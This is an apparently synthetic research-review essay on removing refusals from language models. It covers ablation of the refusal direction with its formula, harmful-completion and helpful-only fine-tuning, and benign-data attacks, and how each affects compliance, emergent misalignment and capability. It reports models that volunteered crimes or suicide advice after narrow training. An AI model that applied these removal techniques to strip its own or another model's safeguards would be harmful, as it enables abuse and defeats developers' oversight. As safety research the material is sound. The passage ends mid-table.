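# How the method used to remove refusals affects misalignment and capability in language models

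## Refusal, four ways of removing it, and three kinds of side effect

Refusal, in a chat model, is a reply that declines a request, such as one for help building a weapon or harassing a colleague. Developers deliberately train language models to refuse, and other people (sometimes the same developers) later remove the behavior. Refusal removal is any change to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that makes it answer requests its developers trained it to decline. Several different procedures achieve this, and their side effects differ. Some leave the model's other behavior mostly unchanged, while others cause it to give malicious advice in response to innocent questions or to do worse at ordinary tasks. The side effects reported for each procedure depend partly on what researchers choose to measure.

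### How a chat model comes to refuse, and who wants it to stop

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and skill, but not a dependable policy about which requests to answer. Developers add that policy afterwards through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply prompts with the replies they want and adjust the weights so that the model assigns those replies a higher probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The grader is often a second language model working from a written rubric, so developers only have to describe a good answer rather than write one.

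Models can learn to refuse through both. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, says developers usually fine-tune a model over several rounds on malicious and benign requests, teaching it to decline the malicious ones and follow the rest. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, give a small-scale example. They wrote a constitution of five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm, and trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow it. They first trained it on synthetic documents about the rules, then used supervised fine-tuning on answers consistent with them, and finally used reinforcement learning in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each answer against the constitution. Before this training, gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to plainly worded harmful requests,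 but it answered 8% of them harmfully when the researchers reworded them as math problems. The extra training lowered that 8% share.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, argue that refusal is fragile because developers add it to a model that already has broad capabilities. That seems right as an explanation of why refusal is easy to remove, but it leaves open how much else about the model changes when refusal is removed.

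People want a model without refusals for different reasons. Laboratories and government institutes that test whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon learn little about its abilities when it refuses. Security researchers need realistic attacks to test defenses against. Some professionals routinely handle disturbing material. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) treats excessive refusal in court work as a fault to correct. It reports that deleting the internal direction behind refusal cut the share of summaries that a judge model flagged as sanitized from 12.3% to 3.7%, though these figures are rough because the judge model was only moderately reliable and the summaries differed in length. The same edit raised the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard test set, from 14.5% to 55.5%. Attackers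 want a model that complies with such requests, and they can make the edit themselves if the model is open-weight.

If removing refusals also makes a model less skilled, that is a nuisance to an attacker but a more serious problem for an evaluator, who may mistake a dangerous model for an incapable one.

### The four methods

Refusal-direction ablation, also called abliteration or weight orthogonalization, edits the model without gradient-based training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran harmful and harmless instructions through 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They took the difference between the average activations on the two sets, which gave them a direction in activation space. Deleting the activations' component along this direction sharply reduced refusals, while adding the direction made the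 models refuse even harmless requests, such as one about the physical benefits of yoga. The deletion can be done while the model runs or built permanently into its weights, with the same result. Finding the direction requires requests but no harmful answers, so the model never gets an example of an assistant doing harm.

Harmful-completion fine-tuning reverses the developers' own technique by training the model to imitate replies that carry out harmful requests. The model is also trained on whatever else those replies contain, such as an eager tone or factual mistakes. A reinforcement-learning variant supplies only the requests. In the version Kabir and Tiganj study, the model writes its own answers, and a judge model gives the highest rewards to those that most strongly violate a safety policy. The two variants may have different side effects, because the supervised one trains the model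 on text it didn't write, while the reinforcement one selects among answers it could already write.

Developers train a helpful-only model to comply with every request, whereas an HHH model refuses some because they train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. They can make a helpful-only model by leaving out safety training or by reversing it afterwards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only GPT-4o by filtering safety-relevant queries and refusals out of the post-training data, then training the model against a reward model to answer every query. For a helpful-only version of the reasoning model o3-mini, OpenAI excluded all safety data, but the model still refused in some domains, so omission alone does not guarantee compliance. Reversing safety training overlaps with harmful-completion fine-tuning,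 since both can show the model harmful requests with compliant answers. Helpful-only training differs mostly in its aim, which is to produce a complete assistant that refuses nothing.

A benign-looking data attack weakens refusal by fine-tuning a model on examples that each appear harmless. An attacker may choose such data to get past a provider's screening, but a customer with no bad intentions can unknowingly cause the same damage. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on benign data alone can remove a model's safety behavior. Any side effect is harder to trace to its cause because the training data contains nothing a reviewer would object to.

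### Three side effects that studies tend to merge

Spillover is any change in behavior beyond the refusals that somebody meant to remove. The word hides at least three different things.

Compliance spread is the loss of refusal in categories of harm that the removal did not target. It is a side effect only if some refusals were meant to stay. Kabir and Tiganj used reinforcement learning to make models comply with a single category of harmful request, and found that the models complied with other categories almost as readily. The main exception was the model trained on privacy violations. Training can also limit compliance to requests worded a certain way. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests phrased as math problems and penalized it for answering the plain versions. Harmful answers to the math versions rose from 8% to 82%, while harmful answers to the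 plain versions barely changed.

Emergent misalignment is malicious or power-seeking behavior that appears after narrow training, on prompts unrelated to that training. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, in models they had trained to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly but had not asked for anything illegal.

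Capability loss is lower performance on ordinary tasks such as reasoning, factual accuracy or following instructions. It involves no ill will, but it can distort measurements of the other two effects.

Suppose Model A answers 95 of 100 harmful requests but gives no malicious replies to 100 neutral questions. Model B answers only 15 of the same harmful requests but gives 20 malicious replies to the neutral questions. Model A would be more useful to a criminal, but Model B is more worrying to rely on because it can behave harmfully even when the user asks for nothing harmful. If a study tested only harmful requests, B would appear safer. Neither test would show whether either model can still do arithmetic.

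### How researchers measure them

Many studies measure harmful compliance with StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It contains 313 harmful requests in six categories, among them violence, disinformation and non-violent crime. A judge model reads each request with the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

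score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0. An answer with top marks for specificity and a middling 3 for persuasiveness scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives a feel for the scale. A score of 0.50 typically means hedged, partial help with limited useful content, 0.75 means the harmful content with some cautious framing around it, and 1.00 means full compliance.

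The ratings are there because earlier graders often counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success, even if it was useless. Souly and colleagues compared several graders with the ratings of five human labelers on 1,361 answers. Searching for stock refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the StrongREJECT rubric overstated it by 0.01. Arditi and colleagues also searched for refusal phrases, but they reported the result as a refusal score and used a classifier to detect harmful content for a separate safety score.

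StrongREJECT deliberately combines willingness and ability in one score, so a model that refuses nothing but writes gibberish gets the same 0 as a model that refuses everything. If a removal method damages a model, its score falls, and a reader could easily mistake the damage for residual refusal, the share of harmful requests that a model still declines after removal. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past refusals, tended to reduce capability, while *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) argues the opposite for more recent systems. Either way, a comparison of removal methods should give the plain refusal rate beside the StrongREJECT score.

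Studies usually measure emergent misalignment by asking a model open-ended questions and having a second model grade the answers. OpenAI calls the percentage of answers graded as misaligned the "misalignment score." Wang and colleagues use 44 prompts, which range from asking what the model would do as ruler of the world to a user saying they are bored. Their judge rates how evil each valid answer is from 1 to 5 and counts 4 and 5 as misaligned, with separate labels for refusals and incoherent text. Other studies have the judge give a score from 0 to 100. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, while the judge in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) rates alignment with human values and treats clear refusals separately. Because these schemes differ, a 10% misalignment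 rate under one may not be equivalent to 10% under another.

Any single figure may also be imprecise. The original evaluation had only eight questions, so Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a set of 822 for *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Models tended to give more malicious answers to questions that were closer to the training data in the base model's internal representations (the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73). The score from a short list of questions can therefore depend on whether they happen to be close to the training data. Their judge's scores also correlated only moderately with human scores on 200 answers (about 0.6), which is good enough to detect a large effect but less reliable for ranking two methods a few points apart.

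When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, misalignment and incoherence rose together, but the misalignment rate was under 1% at checkpoints below their incoherence limit. Some of the apparent misalignment was probably incoherent text.

Capability is the easiest of the three to measure because standard benchmarks exist for knowledge across many subjects (MMLU), difficult science questions (GPQA), following instructions (IFEval and IFBench) and resisting popular falsehoods (TruthfulQA). But a study can miss a drop in capability if it leaves one of them out. In the criminal-court study, deleting the refusal direction changed scores on MMLU, IFEval and HellaSwag, a commonsense test, by at most one point each, but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 7.1 points.

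### When the judge counts compliance as misalignment

The judge prompt in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes the bottom of its scale as "harmful, dangerous, unethical." This is reasonable for neutral questions, but any competent answer to a request for harmful instructions will score near zero. The more successfully a method removes refusals, the more misalignment it will therefore appear to cause, regardless of its other effects.

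If we pool the invented models' replies to the 100 harmful requests and the 100 neutral questions, and count every harmful reply as misaligned, Model A has 95 misaligned replies out of 200, or 47.5%. Model B has 35, or 17.5%, with 15 from the harmful requests and 20 from the neutral questions. Model A therefore appears nearly three times as misaligned as Model B, even though it never volunteered anything malicious.

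Experiments can test whether a model that has come to comply with harmful requests also produces harmful content when nobody asks for it. To find out, researchers have to ask questions that contain no harmful request and look for harmful content in the answers. One could defensibly use a broader definition, on which a model that explains how to hurt people is misaligned with human values, whoever asks. But on that definition removing refusals causes misalignment by definition, so no experiment is needed to show it.

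Wang and colleagues' rubric is a mixed case. It counts suggesting illegal acts as evil, which would be circular for harmful requests, but many of their questions have innocent answers, so a model that recommends robbery is volunteering it. Their helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% on this test before any further training. About half of the offending replies recommended suicide to users who had asked a benign question about a problem in their lives, and most of the others were unsolicited insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The suicide recommendations plainly go beyond compliance. It is less clear that the reckless instructions do, since some of the questions ask about dangerous activities. Wang and colleagues interpret the pattern as generalization from helpful-only training, confined to a few narrow areas, which they could conclude only by reading the replies behind the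 percentage.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare the methods, researchers have to apply them to the same model. In Kabir and Tiganj's experiments, reinforcement learning toward harmful compliance raised the HellaSwag score of Qwen2.5-7B from 65.7 to 71.7 and lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B from 71.7 to 65.4. If one team had tested this method on Qwen and another had tested ablation on Llama, readers could have mistaken a difference between the models for a difference between the methods.

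The models being compared should also have similar rates of residual refusal, since a method that has removed little refusal has had little chance to do damage. In Halloran's results for a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, the original model refused 81.2% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 34.8% after fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples and 70.6% after ablation. Any difference in side effects between the two altered models may therefore partly reflect how much refusal each method removed.

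Fine-tuning on anything changes a model somewhat, so a study needs two controls, the untouched original and a copy trained on a similar amount of harmless data. Wang and colleagues trained some models on correct advice and others on incorrect advice, and only the incorrect advice produced broad misalignment, which links the effect to the content. Their helpful-only GPT-4o shows why the untouched original matters. Fine-tuning it on benign human-written data or on examples of gaming a task's grading raised its misalignment score to as much as three times the starting level, mostly through the same kinds of reply it had given before. Ablation involves no training, so the nearest equivalent would be to delete an unrelated direction and check what damage that does.

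Finally, a single study has to measure all three side effects on the same altered models, and this is the requirement existing work most often fails to meet. Halloran compares two methods on six models and tests capability thoroughly, but does not test for emergent misalignment. Kabir and Tiganj cover compliance spread for reinforcement learning and capability for all their methods, but they use personality questionnaires instead of the free-form questions used in the misalignment literature. Khursheed and colleagues measure harmful compliance, misalignment and capability on a single starting model, but they trained it to comply only when a request is written as a math problem, which is a narrower change than most people who remove refusals intend.

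## Evidence from inside models: what each method changes

Behavioral tests can show that one way of removing refusals has more side effects than another, but not why. To find out, researchers have studied the activations of open-weight models. They can locate the signals associated with refusal, delete or strengthen them, and see how the model's answers change.

### Refusal as a direction in the residual stream

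A transformer, the type of network behind most chat models, keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, for each token it processes. The list starts as a representation of the token alone. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back, so a late layer works with the sum of everything the earlier layers added. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, and the further the point lies along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

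The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues deleted is the difference of averages described earlier. At a given layer and token position,

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Anything the two sets of requests have in common, such as being short instructions in English, mostly cancels out. The researchers computed many candidate directions, from different layers and positions, and kept one for each model. They looked for a direction that prevented refusals when deleted and caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model's behavior as little as possible. This procedure therefore favors directions with few side effects, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers does not select for this.

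To delete the direction, they scaled r to length 1 and replaced every activation h with

h' = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts that amount. In Llama-3 8B, one of the 13 chat models, this deletion cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%.

A small example shows what else such a deletion can change. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 2). Then r·h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, and

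h' = (5, 2) − 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.24, −1.68)

The deletion leaves nothing along r. If later layers read another trait, such as politeness, along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r, that reading stays at 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. But the reading for a trait along (1, 0) unintentionally falls from 5 to 2.24. The drop of 2.76 is the overlap between the two directions (0.6) multiplied by the amount of r in the original activation (4.6).

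Spillover from ablation therefore depends on how much other traits overlap with r and how strongly a prompt activates r. Harmless prompts activate it only weakly, so ablation should barely affect them. Consistent with this, Arditi and colleagues found that on a random sample of harmless instructions, the ablated Llama-3 8B gave answers almost indistinguishable from the original model's, and often identical. Subtracting a fixed amount of r from every activation is a cruder edit because it pushes harmless activations well outside their normal range.

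The formula describes only the immediate effect of deleting r. A later layer might use r as one of several inputs to another computation, so deleting r could alter a trait even if that trait's direction is at right angles to r. Researchers can use overlap as a first estimate of the damage, but they still have to check the model's answers.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) describes a case where deleting a direction did a lot of damage. Some models developed in China avoid or slant their answers on politically sensitive subjects. Frank estimated a direction for political sensitivity and deleted it from four models. Afterwards, three of them never described the wrong historical event, and they made up facts slightly less often (12.5% of answers, down from 15.6%). But Qwen3-8B described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Frank counts 72% of its answers as confabulated.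 In this model, the direction probably carried facts about the subject as well as the tendency to censor it. Frank also subtracted at least twice the component along the direction in Qwen3-8B, more than the formula above does, which may have made the damage worse. However, deleting the same model's safety-refusal direction equally strongly produced no wrong events, so the strength of the deletion alone does not explain the result.

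Estimates of overlap can also be badly wrong. Frank first estimated the safety direction in another model, Yi-1.5-9B, from 8 pairs of prompts and found an overlap of 0.83 with the political direction. With 120 pairs the estimate fell to 0.06, which means that deleting one direction would remove almost none of the other, rather than most of it as the first estimate implied.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

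If r represented harm in general, deleting it might leave a model unable to tell a dangerous request from a safe one. Arditi and colleagues call r the refusal direction because of what it does, but say it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. One of their results suggests this, because r was already much stronger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones in base models, which have had no chat training and do not refuse harmful requests. Safety training seems to have linked this existing signal to refusal.

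Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that harmfulness and refusal are two signals, which earlier work had treated as one. They read the activations of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat formatting that follows it. The models' mistakes were the most useful cases. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the formatting they resembled those for harmless requests it had accepted. The activations therefore seemed to track harmfulness at the first point and the decision to refuse at the second. Without the formatting tokens, Llama-3 8B refused only 58.9% of harmful requests, compared with 96.0% with them.

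Grouping activations in this way shows only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations directly. They computed a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either direction to the activations could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3 8B, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

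To separate recognizing harm from refusing, the researchers used a task in which the two call for different words. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No," which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly," as if the model now judged the request dangerous, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No." For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No," but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

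This suggests that a model may still recognize harm after ablation but no longer act on it. In one example consistent with this, Arditi and colleagues asked the ablated Llama-3 8B which of five requests it would accept. It rejected the same three as the original model, including one for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail, but its reasons no longer made sense. Its stated reason for rejecting the Molotov request was that it was "a factual question." One example is weak evidence, and the model may just have been repeating a learned description of its own behavior.

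How cleanly ablation separates the two signals may also depend on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in layers 20 to 28. Zhao and colleagues found an average overlap of about 0.1 in Llama-2, but an average can hide layers where the overlap is large. Since ablation deletes the refusal direction r at every layer, it could remove part of the harmfulness signal in the middle of the network even if the two directions are almost independent near the end.

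In five model families, Chua and colleagues also found that models registered harmful content while writing it, even when a jailbreak had kept them from registering harm in the prompt. Calling this "recognition" may overstate the result. The researchers found the response-side harmfulness direction by comparing harmful and benign text, so it could partly reflect the subject matter. The experiment with the added question is better evidence that a model uses the signal to make a judgment.

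### Several refusal directions, but few working backups

Later research has complicated the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes regions of activation space, called concept cones, in which every direction controls refusal. Each cone contains all the directions that can be made by adding a few basis directions in non-negative proportions. All the tested models, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones with up to five dimensions.

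*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for 11 categories of refusal. Their overlaps were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any one of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and wrongly refusing more harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of refusal features that all categories share, with extra features that affect the style of the refusal. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were fairly similar across types of risk, while harmfulness directions varied more. The two papers may categorize refusals differently.

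Ablating one refusal direction can leave much of the others intact, but what remains often does very little. If a second refusal direction has an overlap of 0.5 with the deleted direction r, it keeps about 87% of its length (the square root of 1 − 0.5²). In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) deleted one refusal direction from each of four models, and all four became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the other directions do not work as backups. A model can have many features related to refusal and still depend on one of them to trigger refusal.

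Coalson and Hong trained models to have several directions that could each cause refusal on their own. They repeatedly found a refusal direction, deleted it along with the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. Six kinds of jailbreak succeeded against the resulting models only 1.6% of the time on average. Ablating refusal in such a model would mean deleting more directions, each of which might overlap with something the model uses for other tasks. So ablation may do little damage to the capabilities of today's chat models partly because of how developers happen to train them.

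Even in ordinary models, a single direction does not fully account for refusal. Halloran's ablated reasoning model still refused most harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues found that an ablated Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but with only 22.6% with its default one. The default prompt contains safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording did not fully explain the difference.

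### How persona affects refusal

A persona is the character a model acts as, inferred from consistent patterns in its answers. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested whether changing a model's persona would change its refusals. They estimated a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under instructions that encouraged compliance with those under instructions that discouraged it. When they added this direction to the activations while the models answered the StrongREJECT requests, the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.

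The compliant persona only partly opposes the refusal direction. Their overlap was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, whereas an exact reversal would give −1. When Zhong and Li tried to bring refusals back by adding the refusal direction at an early layer of Llama, the refusal rate stayed at 2.6%, but adding it at two late layers raised the rate to 65.5%. They conclude that the persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed, which is what they mean by calling refusal "downstream" of persona.

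I think the evidence for this is weaker than their headline result suggests.

Zhong and Li restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8% by deleting the persona direction at the same layer where they had just added it, so the deletion largely undid their own change. Deleting it two layers later is a better test. That restored the rate to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% for a random direction, so much of the effect was still carried along the persona direction. But they had added the persona at a late layer, which partly determined where they would find its influence. Under the compliant persona, 56.2% of Llama's answers were degenerate, and only 42.2% got past refusal. Its StrongREJECT score was just 0.07, which did not reflect the change.

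Role-play prompts offer a more natural test because the prompt supplies the persona. *HARC* includes a role-play jailbreak that suppressed the refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B but left the harmfulness signal active. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports attempts to restore refusal in Falcon-Mamba, a language model without the attention mechanism found in transformers. Suppressing the persona direction lowered the success rate of role-play requests only from 81.5% to 79.5%, while strengthening refusal lowered it to 38.0% and doing both lowered it to 17.5%. Persona clearly affects refusal here, but removing the persona does not by itself restore refusal. In Mistral-7B, the combined change lowered the success rate only from 86.0% to 51.0%.

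The overlaps that Zhong and Li measured imply that deleting refusal should have little direct effect on either of their persona measures, at least at the layer they examined. The compliant persona had an overlap of −0.18 with refusal. In the two-number example, where the activation contained 4.6 units of r, deleting r would raise a reading with that overlap by about 0.8, much less than the 2.76 change in the trait that overlapped heavily with r. The other measure was an "assistant axis," the difference between activations when a model acts as its default assistant and when a prompt disrupts that role. Its overlap with refusal was −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen.

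### Changing the persona or eroding safety

These findings suggest a hypothesis about why the removal methods have different side effects. Ablation interrupts refusal after the model has represented a request as harmful, and leaves the model's persona mostly intact. Training on harmful answers may instead change the persona. Such training could make harmful answers more likely either by weakening refusal or by shifting the model toward a persona that gives them readily, and a persona shift would also affect replies to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues found an internal "toxic persona" feature, which is consistent with this hypothesis.

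The hypothesis's predictions for the other two methods are less definite. Helpful-only training should encourage a compliant persona, which need not be malicious, although the distinction could become less clear if the compliant answers show contempt for the people they might hurt. Training on benign-looking data should weaken refusal without making the model malicious, because the data contains no harmful answers to imitate. The internal studies of refusal and persona above did not test either prediction.

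The refusal signal is "late" in that it follows harm recognition as the model processes a request, but it is not necessarily in the last layers. Its presence in base models suggests that r also contains some information about harm, so ablation could be less selective than the hypothesis implies.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) offers a rival account that doesn't require a new persona. It proposes that safety training creates shared internal directions that support many kinds of good behavior. Narrow training on bad examples weakens those directions, and the model falls back toward the habits of its base version. A model trained to write insecure code might then give cruel advice because the same directions had been suppressing both.

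Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model, and a chat model further trained on insecure code. The chat model gave a low probability to a sentence in which an assistant wishes it could kill dangerous humans, while the base and insecure-code models gave it similar, much higher probabilities. Giordani then took the difference between the chat model's average activations and the base model's as an "alignment direction." In early layers, the insecure-code model was close to the chat model along this direction, but in deeper layers it moved toward the base model.

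Giordani tested whether different safety behaviors share directions by comparing how chat training had changed the model's activations on insecure code and on toxic replies. The largest component of the change for toxic replies closely matched the second-largest component for insecure code. This supports the idea that the behaviors share mechanisms, but it does not show that weakening a direction in one area causes bad behavior in the other. Giordani also did not compare the insecure-code model's activations with those of a model trained on secure code, so some of the movement toward the base model might come from fine-tuning on any code.

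Giordani compared two training sets that had the same insecure code as answers. Users asked for ordinary code in the first set, and in the second they asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Betley and colleagues had found that only the first kind of training caused broad misalignment. Giordani computed the weight changes that individual examples from each set would produce, and found that changes from different sets were often unrelated or opposed. Giordani doesn't claim that this analysis alone proves erosion. The opposition may also be less significant than it seems, because Giordani subtracted the average change before comparing. If that average covered both sets, any consistent difference between the sets would put their changes on opposite sides of it.

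Still, the behavioral result is hard to explain if erosion depends only on what the model learns to write, since the answers were the same. The cases differed in whether the assistant was harming an unsuspecting user or helping one who had asked, which fits the persona account naturally. Giordani can explain the result by saying that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer, but this brings the two accounts closer together. A direction that separates a chat model from its base version might itself be part of the assistant's persona.

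Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment doesn't settle the matter either. They trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the models began accepting other harmful requests. The models' harmfulness signal hardly changed, which counts against any version of erosion in which the model loses the ability to distinguish harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues report a similar result for the refusal representation and suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes the surface style of responses. If that is right, some fine-tuning on harmful completions may neither create a malicious persona nor erode much of the underlying safety mechanisms. But they did not test for malicious answers to neutral questions, so their models may not have been broadly misaligned.

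### Observations that would separate the accounts

An informative experiment would take a model with little or no safety training and fine-tune it on narrow harmful data. If misalignment comes from the erosion of safety training, fine-tuning should add few malicious answers to neutral questions, because there is little to erode. If it comes from a new persona, such answers should still become more common. Helpful-only models are plausible subjects if researchers measure their misalignment before fine-tuning and check that developers removed more than refusals.

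Comparisons with the base model could also help distinguish erosion from a persona. If erosion is the cause, a misaligned chat model should move back toward its base version and roughly stop there. A persona could take it further, making it more malicious than the base model or shifting its activations in a direction where the base and chat models hardly differ. Giordani's comparison along a single alignment direction would miss such a shift in activations. Comparing behavior is difficult in practice because base models do not reliably answer questions. Researchers would need to give them enough context to act as an assistant without steering them toward good or bad behavior.

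Researchers could also try to reverse the misalignment by editing directions inside the model. If the persona account is right, deleting the malicious-persona direction should reduce malicious answers across many subjects, even if the model still complies with harmful requests. If the erosion account is right, deleting that direction should do little, while strengthening the weakened alignment direction should repair several safety behaviors together. These tests would again need random directions as a control.

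It is hard to find directions that represent what their names suggest. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) estimates a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses, and warns that it may also capture differences in content or style. Deleting that direction might make a model's responses less crude or change their topic without making the model less malicious. Giordani's two training sets suggest a partial remedy. If the answers are identical and only the user's stated purpose differs, a direction computed from the answer tokens can't simply reflect different wording in the answers, though it could still contain information about the user's prompt.

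Ablation can also test the late-signal hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, an ablated model should answer harmful requests but show almost no new malice on neutral questions, and its persona readings should barely change. If refusal shares its direction with many other safety behaviors, deleting that direction should damage them too. Arditi and colleagues found that ablated models' answers to harmless instructions were nearly unchanged, which favors the first prediction, but requests for a list of Mexican foods give a model few chances to be malicious. A fair test would use the open-ended questions that expose emergent misalignment.

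## Two removal methods tested on the same models

If ablation interrupts refusal and leaves the rest of a model mostly alone, an ablated model should keep more of its skill than one trained to imitate harmful answers. Halloran tested this by applying both methods to the same six open-weight models. Three were instruction-tuned models, which answer directly (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B). The other three were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer: a second version of Qwen3-4B, and two models that DeepSeek built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

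For ablation, Halloran adapted Arditi and colleagues' procedure and built the deletion into the weights. For fine-tuning, the data was almost entirely harmless book text for the models to continue, plus a small share of harmful requests with jailbreak wording and compliant answers. This is a diluted form of harmful-completion fine-tuning, which makes the harmful examples harder for a provider's screening to catch.

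One of the six models, which Halloran describes as the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, may be the base model. Its listed name lacks the "Instruct" label that the other two instruction-tuned models carry. Being the base model would also fit its original instruction-following score of 54.6, far below the other two models' 79.9 and 86.8.

### How much refusal each method removed

On the StrongREJECT requests, ablation lowered the refusal rate of the instruction-tuned models by an average of 74.4%, and fine-tuning lowered it by 62.3%. Among the reasoning models, fine-tuning lowered the rate more, by 45.3% compared with 29.3% for ablation. These are relative changes. For example, ablation lowered the refusal rate of the reasoning Qwen2.5-14B from 39.3% to 26.5%, a drop of 12.8 percentage points, or 32.5% of the original rate.

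Each method removed more refusal than the other on three of the six models. Ablation's effect varied more across models. It cut refusal in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 98.4% to 9.9% but barely affected the reasoning model Qwen3-4B. One possible reason is that Halloran looked for the refusal direction at the tokens just after the request, before a reasoning model starts reasoning. If such a model often decides to refuse while it reasons, a direction found that early could miss part of the decision. The study doesn't test this explanation.

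The fine-tuned models might also have refused less if the test requests had used the same jailbreak wording as the training examples. Halloran doesn't report such a test, but Khursheed and colleagues' experiment with math problems shows that compliance can depend closely on wording.

Across all six models, the average refusal rate was almost the same after ablation (32.4%) as after fine-tuning (30.9%). It is therefore reasonably fair to compare the two methods' average side effects, though not their results on some individual models. The table gives the percentages for the original, ablated and fine-tuned versions of each model, in that order.

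| Model | Refusals | TruthfulQA errors | Summaries with errors | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4 / 38.7 / 24.6 | 47.2 / 48.1 / 60.4 | 34.0 / 35.3 / 67.3 | 86.8 / 86.3 / 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 / 9.9 / 24.9 | 53.8 / 56.6 / 64.0 | 54.7 / 43.3 / 96.7 | 79.9 / 80.3 / 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 / 22.4 / 50.8 | 50.6 / 54.1 / 59.8 | 30.7 / 30.7 / 78.0 | 54.6 / 53.6 / 27.6 |
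| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2 / 70.6 / 34.8 | 51.8 / 54.6 / 59.6 | 38.7 / 37.3 / 69.3 | 38.0 / 38.5 / 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.4 / 26.2 / 21.7 | 58.7 / 64.9 / 65.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 / 91.3 | 64.3 / 64.7 / 35.9 |
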